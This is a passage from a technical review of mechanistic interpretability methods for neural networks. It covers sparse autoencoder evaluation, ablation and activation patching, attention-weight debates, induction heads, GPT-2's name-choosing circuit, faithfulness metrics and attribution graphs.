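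Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, report a different failure, which they call sharding. Several features share nearly the same direction but are active in different contexts. In one SAE, a feature for "the" and a feature for possessives such as "whose" had directions with a cosine similarity of 0.74. The first was active on 316 tokens and the second on 57, but they were active together on only 7. Adding either direction to the model's activations changed its output in much the same way. A researcher tracing what the model does would therefore see two features even though the model may have only one.

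Zhang and Wang also checked whether the features that contribute most to the activations are the clearest ones. Across more than 600 SAEs, they gave a language model an explanation of a feature and asked it to rank three examples by how strongly the feature responds. The model ranked all three correctly 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features with the largest share of the activation, and 64.1% of the time for the rest. Guessing would give about 17%. They call this hidden polysemanticity because averaging over all features conceals it. The effect is small, though, and was not significant in two of the seven SAE designs. The difference in duplication was larger, with the dominant features typically having 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average feature.

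Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, attribute the problem to SAEs that are too small for the amount of data. They score units on faithfulness, the share of variance the units reproduce, and on a measure they call stability. Neurons scored 100% on faithfulness and 0.5% on stability, while ordinary SAE features scored 48.8% and 68.2%. When they matched the SAE's capacity to the data, both scores exceeded 99% in three models. They also prove that a suitable SAE can identify the underlying units if the activations have the structure their theory assumes.

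But their stability score measures whether the units in one dictionary are separate enough for their combinations to be distinguishable, not whether a second run finds the same units, so it doesn't address the seed results. A dictionary that has to grow with the data also raises Sharkey and colleagues' concern that, in the limit, each data point gets its own feature and the dictionary no longer explains anything.

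### Random networks and random dictionaries

Even a reproducible feature with a clear label may reflect the text rather than anything the network has learned. If a word appears often in the data, the activations of almost any network will contain a trace of it. Bricken and colleagues checked for this by shuffling the weights of their transformer and training an SAE on the resulting activations. Many of the features responded to single tokens such as "span" or "file", and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the others.

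Comparing SAEs trained with different seeds can catch failures that automated explanation scores miss. Gerasimov and colleagues, like Heap and colleagues in 2025, got plausible automatic explanations from SAEs trained on a randomly initialized transformer, but Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the share of features that were stable across seeds fell sharply.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the dictionary instead of the network. In most of their tests on Gemma-2-2B, SAEs whose directions had to stay near their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for automated explanations, 0.69 against 0.72 for identifying a concept from a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts, such as changing the country Paris is in to Japan without changing the language spoken there.

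The restriction required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so training could still change up to 36% of its squared length. When the directions were fixed, the SAE explained 58% of the variance instead of 85%, and a similar SAE scored about 0.6 on editing facts. It still matched the trained SAE at identifying concepts, so that test is the least informative of the four. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a judgment of the method.

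Their experiment with artificial data is harder to rebut. They created activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. A dictionary can therefore explain most of the variance and still miss most rare features, which is a problem for safety researchers because they may be looking for a rare behavior.

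Many researchers now make a more modest claim for SAEs. Paulo and Belrose call the features a useful way of dividing up the activations, and Leask and colleagues suggest trying several dictionary sizes and using whichever suits the task. This may be enough for discovering unknown concepts, because a researcher can treat a surprising feature as a hypothesis and test it by other means, whether or not it is one of the network's true parts. One such discovery was the base64 feature for readable text. Sharkey and colleagues cite another, a single feature that classified the items in a standard language dataset more accurately than the dataset's own labels. SAEs thus let researchers find unexpected concepts again, which they had largely been unable to do when they relied on labeled directions.

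Failing to find a feature in an SAE is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept. According to Sharkey and colleagues, SAEs trained on ordinary text generally lack good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chats have them. The model is the same in both cases, so someone who searched only the first kind of SAE could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent refusal.

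### What the dictionaries left out

Researchers measure how much an SAE's dictionary misses by replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction. In the one-layer transformer, the main dictionary lost 21% of what the MLP layer contributes to prediction, and the largest lost 5.5%. With Gao and colleagues' dictionary inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. When researchers trace behavior through features, they often put the missing part into an "error node", which Sharkey and colleagues describe as containing everything else. Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that they could predict much of this remainder from the original activations with a linear formula, so the SAEs were missing something systematic, not just random noise. Neurons leave no such remainder, because their activations are the layer's activations.

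Dictionary features also replace the network's own basis with one that belongs to a particular training run. One base64 feature in the one-layer transformer is labeled A/1/2357, for the transformer, the dictionary and the feature's position in the dictionary. If researchers retrained the dictionary, that position would hold something else, and they would have to search for the old feature and might not find it. Features are also one step removed from the weights, because they describe the activations that enter or leave a mechanism. Sharkey and colleagues point out that working back to the mechanism takes further analysis, which can be laborious and depend on the dataset.

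Bricken and colleagues compared their features with earlier findings about neurons. They had previously found neurons for base64, hexadecimal numbers and text in capitals in SoLU models, and all three reappeared as dictionary features. The architectures and training data differed, so this is fairly good evidence that these regularities don't depend on the choice of unit. Their features for places such as Canada also loosely resembled the neurons for geographical regions that Goh and colleagues had found in CLIP. But CLIP's neurons for particular people had only narrow counterparts, and its neurons for emotions had no clear counterpart. The lack of a clear counterpart doesn't refute the finding about CLIP, because the new dictionary came from a one-layer text model.

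## Switching parts off and swapping their activity: attention heads and circuits

A label for a neuron or a dictionary feature describes when the unit is active, but not whether the network depends on it. To find out, researchers can ablate the unit and measure how much worse the network does. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, did this to the neurons of image classifiers and compared the damage with each neuron's selectivity:

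$\text{selectivity} = \dfrac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average on all the other classes. A neuron that averages 9 on dogs and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. More selective neurons did not generally matter more to the network, as measured by the damage from ablating them. In a network for handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a network for small color photographs, it was −0.428, mainly because of the early layers. Many highly selective neurons made almost no difference when ablated.

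This result concerns selectivity for the classes the network was trained to predict, not for features such as curves, which many classes share. Morcos and colleagues also ablated neurons one at a time, and if two neurons carry the same signal, removing either one alone may change nothing. A follow-up, *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), confirmed the result for single neurons, but its tests that removed many neurons together found signs that selectivity helps. A small effect from removing one neuron therefore doesn't show that the network makes no use of it, though a large effect does show that the network relies on it.

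### What to put in a unit's place

Researchers who ablate a unit must choose a value to replace its activation. Suppose a unit's activation is 9 when the right answer is "Mary" and 11 when it is "John". Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, which removes the difference between the two cases but also the roughly constant 10 that later layers may rely on. Mean ablation sets it to the average, 10, which removes only the difference. Activation patching, also called resample ablation, copies the value from another run. If copying the 11 into a "Mary" sentence moves the model's answer toward "John", the unit carries some of the information that distinguishes the two sentences.

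No ablation method is best for every model. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found that zero ablation gave noisy results in a language model, but Morcos and colleagues found that mean ablation did more damage than zero ablation in an image classifier.

Patching can also run in either direction. Suppose two units both supply the name "Mary" and the model needs only one of them. Corrupting one unit in a normal run has no effect, because the other still works. Restoring one unit in a corrupted run brings the answer back. The two results are compatible, because the unit is enough by itself but isn't needed while the other works.

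### Reading attention patterns

Attention heads seemed easier to interpret than neurons because their attention weights already have a meaning, and researchers can display them as lines between words. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) tested whether these lines match grammar. For each of BERT's 144 heads, they treated the word that received the most attention as the head's prediction and compared its accuracy with that of always choosing a word at a fixed distance.

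| Grammatical relation | Best head | Best fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner (such as "the") and its noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object and its verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Possessive and its noun | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Noun modifying another noun | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

Some attention heads closely match a single grammatical relation, though no one head captures grammar as a whole. Another head links words that refer to the same person or thing. It picked a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 69% for a system of hand-written rules.

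A large attention weight can also mean that a head is doing very little. In layers 6 to 10, over half of BERT's attention goes to a separator token that marks the end of a passage. Clark and colleagues estimated from gradients that changing this attention would hardly affect BERT's output. They suggest that heads attend to the separator when their function doesn't apply. For instance, the direct-object head mostly attends to the separator from words that aren't nouns.

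In the same year, Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that attention weights do not reliably explain predictions. They studied text classifiers with a single attention layer on top of an LSTM, an older design that processes words in order. The attention weights agreed poorly with other measures of each word's importance, and Jain and Wallace could replace the weights with very different ones and get nearly the same prediction. For example, if three words contribute the values 2, 2 and −1, the weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) both give a total of 1.7, even though the largest weight is on a different word.

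In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the first result but not the conclusion drawn from the second. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that some of the tasks hardly needed attention. On the news-topic task, giving every word equal weight lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, only from 0.964 to 0.960.

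They then tested whether trained attention weights are useful outside their own model, by giving them to a simpler classifier that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, this classifier scored 0.905 with the LSTM's weights and 0.863 with equal weights. With weights from a model trained to make similar predictions with unusual attention, it scored only 0.700. On one medical task, however, the unusual weights did just as well as the normal ones. So attention weights often contain information about which words matter, but a researcher can't assume this for a new task.

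*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the dispute to earlier ones over saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that seem to matter most. The problem persists in newer models. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) found that when a language model was told not to use a certain word, its attention pattern did not indicate whether it would comply. On average, 1.2% of the attention went to the forbidden word when the model avoided it and 1.1% when it didn't, and 0.6% went to "Do not" in both cases.

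### Removing heads

Ablation avoids this problem because it measures how removing a part changes the output. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied translation models with 48 heads in the encoder, the half that processes the source sentence. They multiplied each head's output by a number between 0 and 1, called a gate, and continued training with a penalty on open gates. In one English–Russian model, closing 38 of the 48 gates lowered BLEU, a standard translation score out of 100, by only 0.15 points. The heads whose gates stayed open longest mostly had recognizable roles, such as attending to the next word or linking a verb to its object. But because the encoder could adapt as the gates closed, the small loss doesn't show that the other 38 heads had contributed nothing.

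Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from trained models without retraining them. In a translation model, removing a single encoder head significantly changed the score for only 8 of 96 heads, and half of those removals raised it. But when they removed many heads together, in order of estimated importance, performance fell sharply after about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's. Removing one head at a time had missed the redundancy among heads, as it had among neurons. The effects of removing a head partly carried over to a second dataset, with a correlation above 0.5.

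### What a head copies

Neither attention patterns nor ablation scores show what information a head moves. Elhage and colleagues supplied the missing part in 2021 by writing each head in terms of two matrices. Leaving out a scaling constant, the head's attention weights and its output at position i are

$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j\right), \qquad \text{out}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$

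where $x_i$ is the residual stream at position i. The matrix $W_{QK}$ determines which positions the head attends to, and $W_{OV}$ determines what it writes when it attends to them. An attention map displays only A. Two heads with identical maps can therefore have opposite effects, if one has an OV matrix that raises the score of the word it attends to and the other has one that lowers it.

Elhage and colleagues used this split to explain induction heads, which complete patterns that have occurred earlier in the text. Suppose each word is one token, and a story that has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" has just reached "Mrs" again.

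1. In an early layer, another head has already copied information from each token to the next one. The stream at "Dursley" therefore contains a record that the previous token was "Mrs".
2. In a later layer, the induction head's QK matrix compares the current token, "Mrs", with these records. The best match is at "Dursley", so the head attends there.
3. The head's OV matrix copies "Dursley" and raises its score as the next token.

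The rule works for any pair of tokens, so researchers can identify induction heads with repeated sequences of random tokens. The rule can also cause errors. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) found that models became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in a *Harry Potter* passage once induction heads had formed, because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

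### Do induction heads explain in-context learning?

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in models of every size. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, the unit of prediction loss, during a short period early in training when induction heads also formed. One-layer models showed neither change, which is consistent with the proposal because the mechanism needs heads in two layers. When the researchers altered the architecture so that one layer was enough, in-context learning improved in one-layer models too.

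Their strongest evidence comes from ablation. In small models without MLP layers, removing induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues rated their best evidence for each kind of model:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
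| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" includes no ablations of its full-scale models and uses only about 15 snapshots from each one's training. The paper reports that some induction heads in a model with 13 billion parameters also matched words across languages or recognized abstract patterns, which makes a wider role in in-context learning plausible. But it acknowledges that other mechanisms could have formed during the same period of training as the induction heads.

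In-context learning more often means few-shot learning, where a prompt gives several examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, and the model applies the pattern to a new case. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models. To find function vector heads, they averaged each head's output over prompts for one task and inserted that average into prompts with shuffled answers. If the correct answer became more likely, the head carried information about the task.

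Removing function vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy much more than removing induction heads did. Some heads scored highly as both types, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test while keeping the top function vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, however, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in all but the smallest models, though the difference shrank as models grew. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same split between few-shot accuracy and Olsson and colleagues' measure in three more models.

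The account of how induction heads copy therefore carries over, but whether they drive in-context learning depends on how one defines it. They can still be essential for some tasks. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) found that removing every induction head reduced two models to chance-level performance on artificial sequences, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. Copying also depends on other components. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found that removing the MLP layer next to the strongest induction head hurt copying at least as much as removing the head itself.

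### A circuit for choosing a name

Wang and colleagues wanted to explain a whole behavior instead of a single head. GPT-2 small, a model with 144 heads, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The researchers measured this by the logit difference, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". The difference averaged 3.56 over many sentences of this type, and the model scored the correct name higher in 99.3% of them. For patching and mean ablation, they used sentences with the same grammar but three different names instead of a repeated one.

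They worked backward from the output using path patching, which replaces a head's output only along a chosen route through the model. Three heads in the last few layers strongly raised the score of "Mary" by a direct route. These heads mostly attended to "Mary", and their OV matrices copied names in general. The researchers then looked for earlier heads that caused these three to attend to "Mary" instead of "John", and repeated this step until they had seven classes of heads.

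| Class of head | Active at | Attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | "went" | first "John" | Records that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | second "John" | first "John" | Signals that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction | second "John" | "went" | Sends the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | final "to" | second "John" | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
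| Name mover | final "to" | "Mary" | Raises the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | final "to" | the names | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | final "to" | varies | Copies the name if the name movers are missing |

Together the circuit's 26 heads find the names, discount the one that occurs twice and output the other. Attention maps don't fully show what these heads do, because name movers and negative name movers both attend to the names but have opposite effects. Labels from other tasks can also mislead. An induction head would normally copy "went" here, but in this circuit its output works as a pointer to the first "John".

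### Three tests of the circuit

Wang and colleagues first tested the circuit's faithfulness. They mean-ablated every head outside the circuit and compared the average logit difference of what remained, $F(C)$, with that of the full model, $F(M)$. The gap, $|F(M) - F(C)|$, was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's score.

A faithful circuit may still leave out parts the model uses. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits and needs only one. Either of them is faithful, but if we remove that circuit's heads from the full model, the other one keeps the behavior going. Wang and colleagues therefore tested completeness by requiring

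$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$

to be small for every set K of heads in the circuit, so that the circuit and the full model respond alike when both lose the same heads. The gap was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But a search for the worst cases found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit failed its hardest test.

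The third criterion, minimality, requires that each head affect the circuit's performance once some set of other heads is removed. Every head passed, though some contributed only about 1% of the logit difference.

Choosing a circuit by faithfulness alone would have favored a worse explanation. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit did, even though those heads affect the result.

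When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference surprisingly fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. Four of the eight backup heads they selected had behaved much like name movers before the removal, but others had been doing something different. The researchers suspect that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, had made the model robust to such losses. A network with a part removed may work differently from the intact network, so ablation can understate a part's normal role and reveal mechanisms that are usually dormant.

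The circuit also depends on MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues left running in all the main experiments. Removing any single MLP layer except the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together made the model unable to do the task. The 87% score is therefore for the 26 heads plus all 12 MLP layers.

### Circuits on new inputs

Because the circuit relies on detecting a repeated name, the model should make more errors when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues added sentences such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they added a third "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%. The prediction succeeded, although the researchers admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing about the circuit.

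In the same experiment, the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which never happens in the original sentences. The circuit predicted more errors, but it doesn't describe how the model processes the new sentences. Its scores for faithfulness, completeness and minimality all come from 15 sentence templates, so they may not hold for other wording.

### Letting a program find the circuit

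Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of work, so in 2023 Conmy and colleagues automated part of it with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats heads and MLP layers as nodes in a graph, with an edge wherever one node's output feeds into another. Working backward from the output, it replaces the signal on one edge at a time with the signal from a corrupted prompt, and deletes the edge if the model's predictions change by less than a chosen threshold. On a task where GPT-2 small has to complete a date with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

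Testing every edge is slow in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients:

$\text{effect} \approx (a' - a) \cdot \dfrac{\partial m}{\partial a}$

Here a is the activation in the normal run, a′ is the activation in the corrupted run, and m is the measure of behavior. The estimate can fail badly when m doesn't respond linearly to a. If m = ReLU(a) and a changes from −1 to 3, the true effect is 3, but the gradient at −1 is zero, so the estimate is zero too. Averaging the gradient over the whole path from −1 to 3 gives ¾, and multiplying that by the change in a, which is 4, gives the correct effect of 3. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, describes this averaging as an optional refinement.

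Other methods optimize faithfulness directly. *MechRL* (2026) trains a policy to remove edges from GPT-2 small and rewards it for how closely the remaining circuit reproduces the full model's predictions. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the circuit does no better than an empty one. Such methods make circuits much easier to find, but they depend more on the faithfulness score being meaningful.

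### How far to trust a faithfulness score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the name circuit under several reasonable versions of the same experiment. Scores were lower when they substituted activations from other sentences instead of average activations, and when they ablated at every token position. Scores were higher when they cut only the connections outside the circuit instead of whole heads. The version that best matched Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, with specific connections at specific positions, gave a typical score well above 100%, meaning the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did.

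Even the order of averaging and dividing changes a circuit's score. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 6 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 2.25 / 3.25, or 69%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 50% and 300%, which average 175%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues found that the second gave substantially higher scores.

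Scores also varied widely between prompts, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, so some of its apparent accuracy comes from errors that cancel out.

In some cases, which circuit is correct depends on the ablation the researcher chooses. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes what share of the preceding characters are "x". One edge carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. The edge counts as part of the circuit if the ablation replaces its signal with zeros, which breaks the program, but not if the ablation copies the signal from another input, which changes nothing. Conmy and colleagues had used the circuit defined by zeros as the standard, and ACDC and two other algorithms seemed to fall short of it. All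 three found the circuit perfectly when judged against the one defined by copying.

For the name task, mean ablation preserves the information that the next word should be a name, while zero ablation removes it. Mean ablation therefore tests an explanation of how the model picks between names, while zero ablation tests one that also covers why it produces a name at all. Faithfulness is still worth measuring, but results should be reported with the ablation used. Scores from different studies remain hard to compare, and *CircuitKIT* warns that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) raises a similar problem for comparing versions of a model, since whether two versions appear to share a circuit may depend on the threshold and the kind of graph.

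### From heads to features, and from tasks to prompts

A head or an MLP layer may do several unrelated things, which limits how much a circuit made of them can explain. In 2024 Marks and colleagues built circuits from dictionary features instead, using gradients to estimate each feature's effect and adding error terms for what the SAEs missed. Features are easier to label than whole layers, but small feature circuits can reproduce behavior poorly. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) used feature circuits to study sentences that are ambiguous until a later word settles the meaning. Two circuits in Gemma had faithfulness scores of 0.07 and 0.23, where 1 is a perfect match, and one in the smaller model Pythia 70M scored 3.48. The study describes a score of 0.20 as similar to those of Marks and colleagues. Including more features moved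 the Pythia scores slowly toward 1 but left a larger circuit to interpret.

In 2025 Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which trace how features lead to a particular output. Researchers first train transcoders whose features replace the model's MLP layers. They then run a prompt, add error terms so that the substitute model gives exactly the original output, and hold the attention patterns at their original values. With those patterns fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and errors, so researchers can calculate every contribution and discard the small ones.

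For example, when given a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". The graph for this prompt includes features related to Texas between the features for Dallas and Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They made this change in the original model, so the result is better evidence than the graph alone, which describes the substitute model. The Anthropic team said its methods gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

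### What each change left out

The attention dispute discouraged researchers from treating attention maps as explanations, but it didn't refute what they had found in them. Jain and Wallace tested LSTM classifiers, not BERT, and their experiments don't address whether one of BERT's heads links direct objects to verbs. That finding still holds as a description of where the head attends. Later circuit researchers rarely use it, because they start from a behavior and look for the heads responsible instead of listing what each head does.

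The early work on attention heads left out the MLP layers, which contain most of a typical transformer's weights. Elhage and colleagues could explain induction heads from the weights alone only in models without MLP layers, and Olsson and colleagues said they couldn't yet do the same in models with them. The omission left the new explanations incomplete, but no earlier explanation was lost. Conmy and colleagues put whole MLP layers back into the graph, Marks and colleagues divided them into features, and others have since built circuits from individual neurons.

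Researchers gave up generality when they moved to attribution graphs. Wang and colleagues described how GPT-2 handles a type of sentence, but an attribution graph describes only one prompt, so researchers have to compare many graphs to say anything about the type. The loss may be smaller than it looks, since Miller and colleagues found that the name circuit was accurate only on average. Still, predicting how a model will behave on new prompts requires a general claim, even a rough one.

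The explanation of attention is the clearest candidate for a Kuhn loss. The name circuit explains why the name movers attend to "Mary", and the account of induction heads is almost entirely about why they attend where they do. The first attribution graphs took attention patterns as given, so they could show that a head had carried "Mary" to the end of the sentence, but not why it had attended to "Mary" rather than "John".

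Anthropic researchers partly restored this explanation later in 2025. If the stream at each position is approximately a sum of feature directions, a head's attention score splits into contributions from pairs of features:

$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j \approx \sum_a \sum_b f_a\, g_b \left(d_a^\top W_{QK}\, d_b\right)$

Here $f_a$ and $g_b$ are the strengths of the features at the two positions, and $d_a$ and $d_b$ are their directions. In the name task, one large negative term might pair a feature for "John has occurred twice", at the end of the sentence, with a feature for "John" at an earlier position. The dictionary's reconstruction error also affects the score, but that part has no label. The number of terms also grows quickly, so with 100 active features at each position, a single head has 10,000 terms for every pair of positions.

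## The same behaviour analysed in several units

In 2024 two groups reanalysed the name circuit using directions instead of heads. GPT-2 small uses this circuit to choose "Mary" over the repeated name "John". Wang and colleagues had worked out which heads pass information to which others, but not exactly what that information is.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, described each prompt by three properties: the name that occurs once, the name that repeats, and which of the two comes first. They then approximated each activation in the circuit as a sum:

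$a \approx \bar{a} + u_{\text{Mary}} + v_{\text{John}} + p_{\text{Mary first}}$

Here $\bar{a}$ is the average activation over all prompts. The vector $u_{\text{Mary}}$ is the average activation over prompts in which Mary is the single name, minus $\bar{a}$, and the other two vectors are computed the same way. To change the single name from Mary to Anna, the researchers subtracted $u_{\text{Mary}}$ and added $u_{\text{Anna}}$. For all three properties, the model's answer after such an edit matched its answer after a full swap of activations more than 80% of the time. This is weaker evidence for the repeated name, because leaving the activations unedited often gave the same answer as the full swap.

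A head's attention score can also be split into contributions from pairs of these vectors, much as Anthropic researchers did with dictionary features a year later. In one of the three name movers, all but three pairs contributed almost nothing. Two of those pairs fit the original explanation, in which the repeated name and the order of the names both steer attention. The third, which was new, makes the head attend less to "Mary" as well because that name appears only once, so in effect the head tells the two names apart only by their order. This signal seems to come from the other two name movers, which sit one layer earlier and have already copied "Mary" to the end of the sentence. Wang and colleagues had put all three heads in one class.

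A good fit doesn't establish that these are the model's own parts. Makelov and colleagues also tried a dictionary with a separate vector for each combination of name and order. It produced almost the same sums, because each name's vector can absorb half of the order vector:

$u_{\text{Mary, first}} = u_{\text{Mary}} + \tfrac{1}{2}p_{\text{Mary first}}, \qquad v_{\text{John, second}} = v_{\text{John}} + \tfrac{1}{2}p_{\text{Mary first}}$

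Not every choice works, though. A dictionary based on the first, second and third names in the sentence approximated the activations poorly.

### What sparse autoencoders found in the circuit

Makelov and colleagues judged SAEs against their labeled vectors. They trained some SAEs on sentences from the name task and others on ordinary web text. The SAE features matched the role Wang and colleagues had given each head. They marked the repeated name in duplicate token heads, positions in induction heads, and the name to be copied in the output of name movers. This confirms the earlier roles, but not independently, because the researchers looked for interpretations among properties that the original circuit had suggested.

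The features were much less useful for controlling the model. With SAEs trained on the task, changing up to six features could reverse the order signal and slightly change the single name. SAEs trained on web text often needed changes to 32 or more features, which sometimes replaced nearly the whole activation. These web-text SAEs did about as well as task SAEs whose directions were fixed at random. Makelov and colleagues did not tune their SAEs exhaustively, so further tuning might improve these results.

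The SAEs also obscured part of the explanation. In the name mover with the unexpected third signal, information about both names affects the answer about equally. Yet across a wide range of settings, the SAEs learned features for nearly all the single names but for at most 22 of the 216 repeated names. More features for repeated names appeared when the researchers weakened the vectors for the single names, so the SAEs had missed the weaker signal because of the stronger one. They also split the order of the names, which has only two values, across ten or more features with no clear meaning. Someone using only these SAEs could have missed that the head receives the repeated name.

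Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, used SAEs to answer a question Wang and colleagues had left open. The induction heads in the circuit send a "positional signal" about the repeated name, which could have meant the name's place in the sentence or its distance from the earlier mention. Kissane and colleagues trained SAEs on the combined output of all the heads in a layer, then switched off one feature at a time. The three features that mattered most were in layer 5, and each responds to a repeated name according to whether its first mention came before or after the word "and".

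They then tested this idea without SAEs, by replacing the output of layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name with the output from altered prompts:

| Change to the prompt that supplied the output | Share of the logit difference that remained |
|---|---|
| New names, extra text at the start and extra text between the mentions, but the same side of "and" | 93% |
| "And" replaced by "alongside", nothing else changed | 43% |

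The first prompt does little harm, even though it differs from the original in almost every way, while changing one word in the second does a lot of harm. This is strong evidence that the signal depends on "and". It doesn't show how well the model performs when all of it processes a prompt with "alongside", because the rest of the model was still processing the original sentence.

Labeled vectors could not have led to this discovery. In sentences that join the names with "and", the name before "and" always comes first, so Makelov and colleagues' order vector fits both explanations equally well.

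Kissane and colleagues also used SAE features to find a difference between two heads in layer 5 that the label "induction head" doesn't capture, though it is correct for both. Head 5.1 seemed to copy mainly when at least two tokens in a row matched the earlier text, whereas head 5.5 needed only one. Attention patterns confirmed this. On repeated random tokens, head 5.1's average attention to the token it should copy rose from below 0.3 to above 0.7 as the match grew longer, while head 5.5's started at about 0.7. In ordinary text, shortening a long match to one token cut head 5.1's attention from 0.55 to 0.05 but left head 5.5's at 0.43.

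Most head labels probably also leave out some of what the head does. Kissane and colleagues inspected the ten features most closely tied to each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and found only 14 heads whose features were all closely related. One of the other heads copies digits and also helps to complete web addresses, and ablating it hurt both tasks more than ablating any other head in its layer. The roles that Wang and colleagues assigned remain correct for the one task they studied, but are not general descriptions of the heads.

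Even for one task, the heads involved may change during training. A 2024 study by Curt Tigges, Michael Hanna and colleagues tracked circuits for several simple tasks, including the name task, as language models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters were trained. Individual heads started or stopped performing a role, but the overall algorithm stayed much the same. Hu and colleagues cite the result as a case where an explanation is stable at the level of the computation but not of its parts. A claim such as "name movers copy the name that occurs once" could therefore outlast a claim about head 9 in layer 9, even if the unit of analysis never changes.

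### Curve detectors as features and as a loop

The curve neurons in InceptionV1 are the main example from vision. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) trained SAEs on the early layers and tested the resulting features on the same kind of artificial curves that researchers had used to test the neurons. Some features closely matched known curve neurons. Others responded to orientations that no curve neuron covered, so the analysis of neurons had been correct about the curve detectors it found but had missed others.

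Gorton also examined a neuron that responds to curves at two very different angles. The SAE divided it mainly into three features, one for each angle and one that responded to both. When Gorton increased the sparsity penalty, the third feature weakened and the other two grew stronger. This fits the idea that the neuron mixes two concepts, but Gorton chose the strength of the penalty, so the split may partly result from the method. Gorton presents all these results as examples, not as a systematic test.

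Gorton rechecked how the units respond but not how the network builds them. Olah and colleagues' most distinctive evidence was that the incoming weights assemble a curve from shorter pieces, and Gorton did not repeat that analysis with features.

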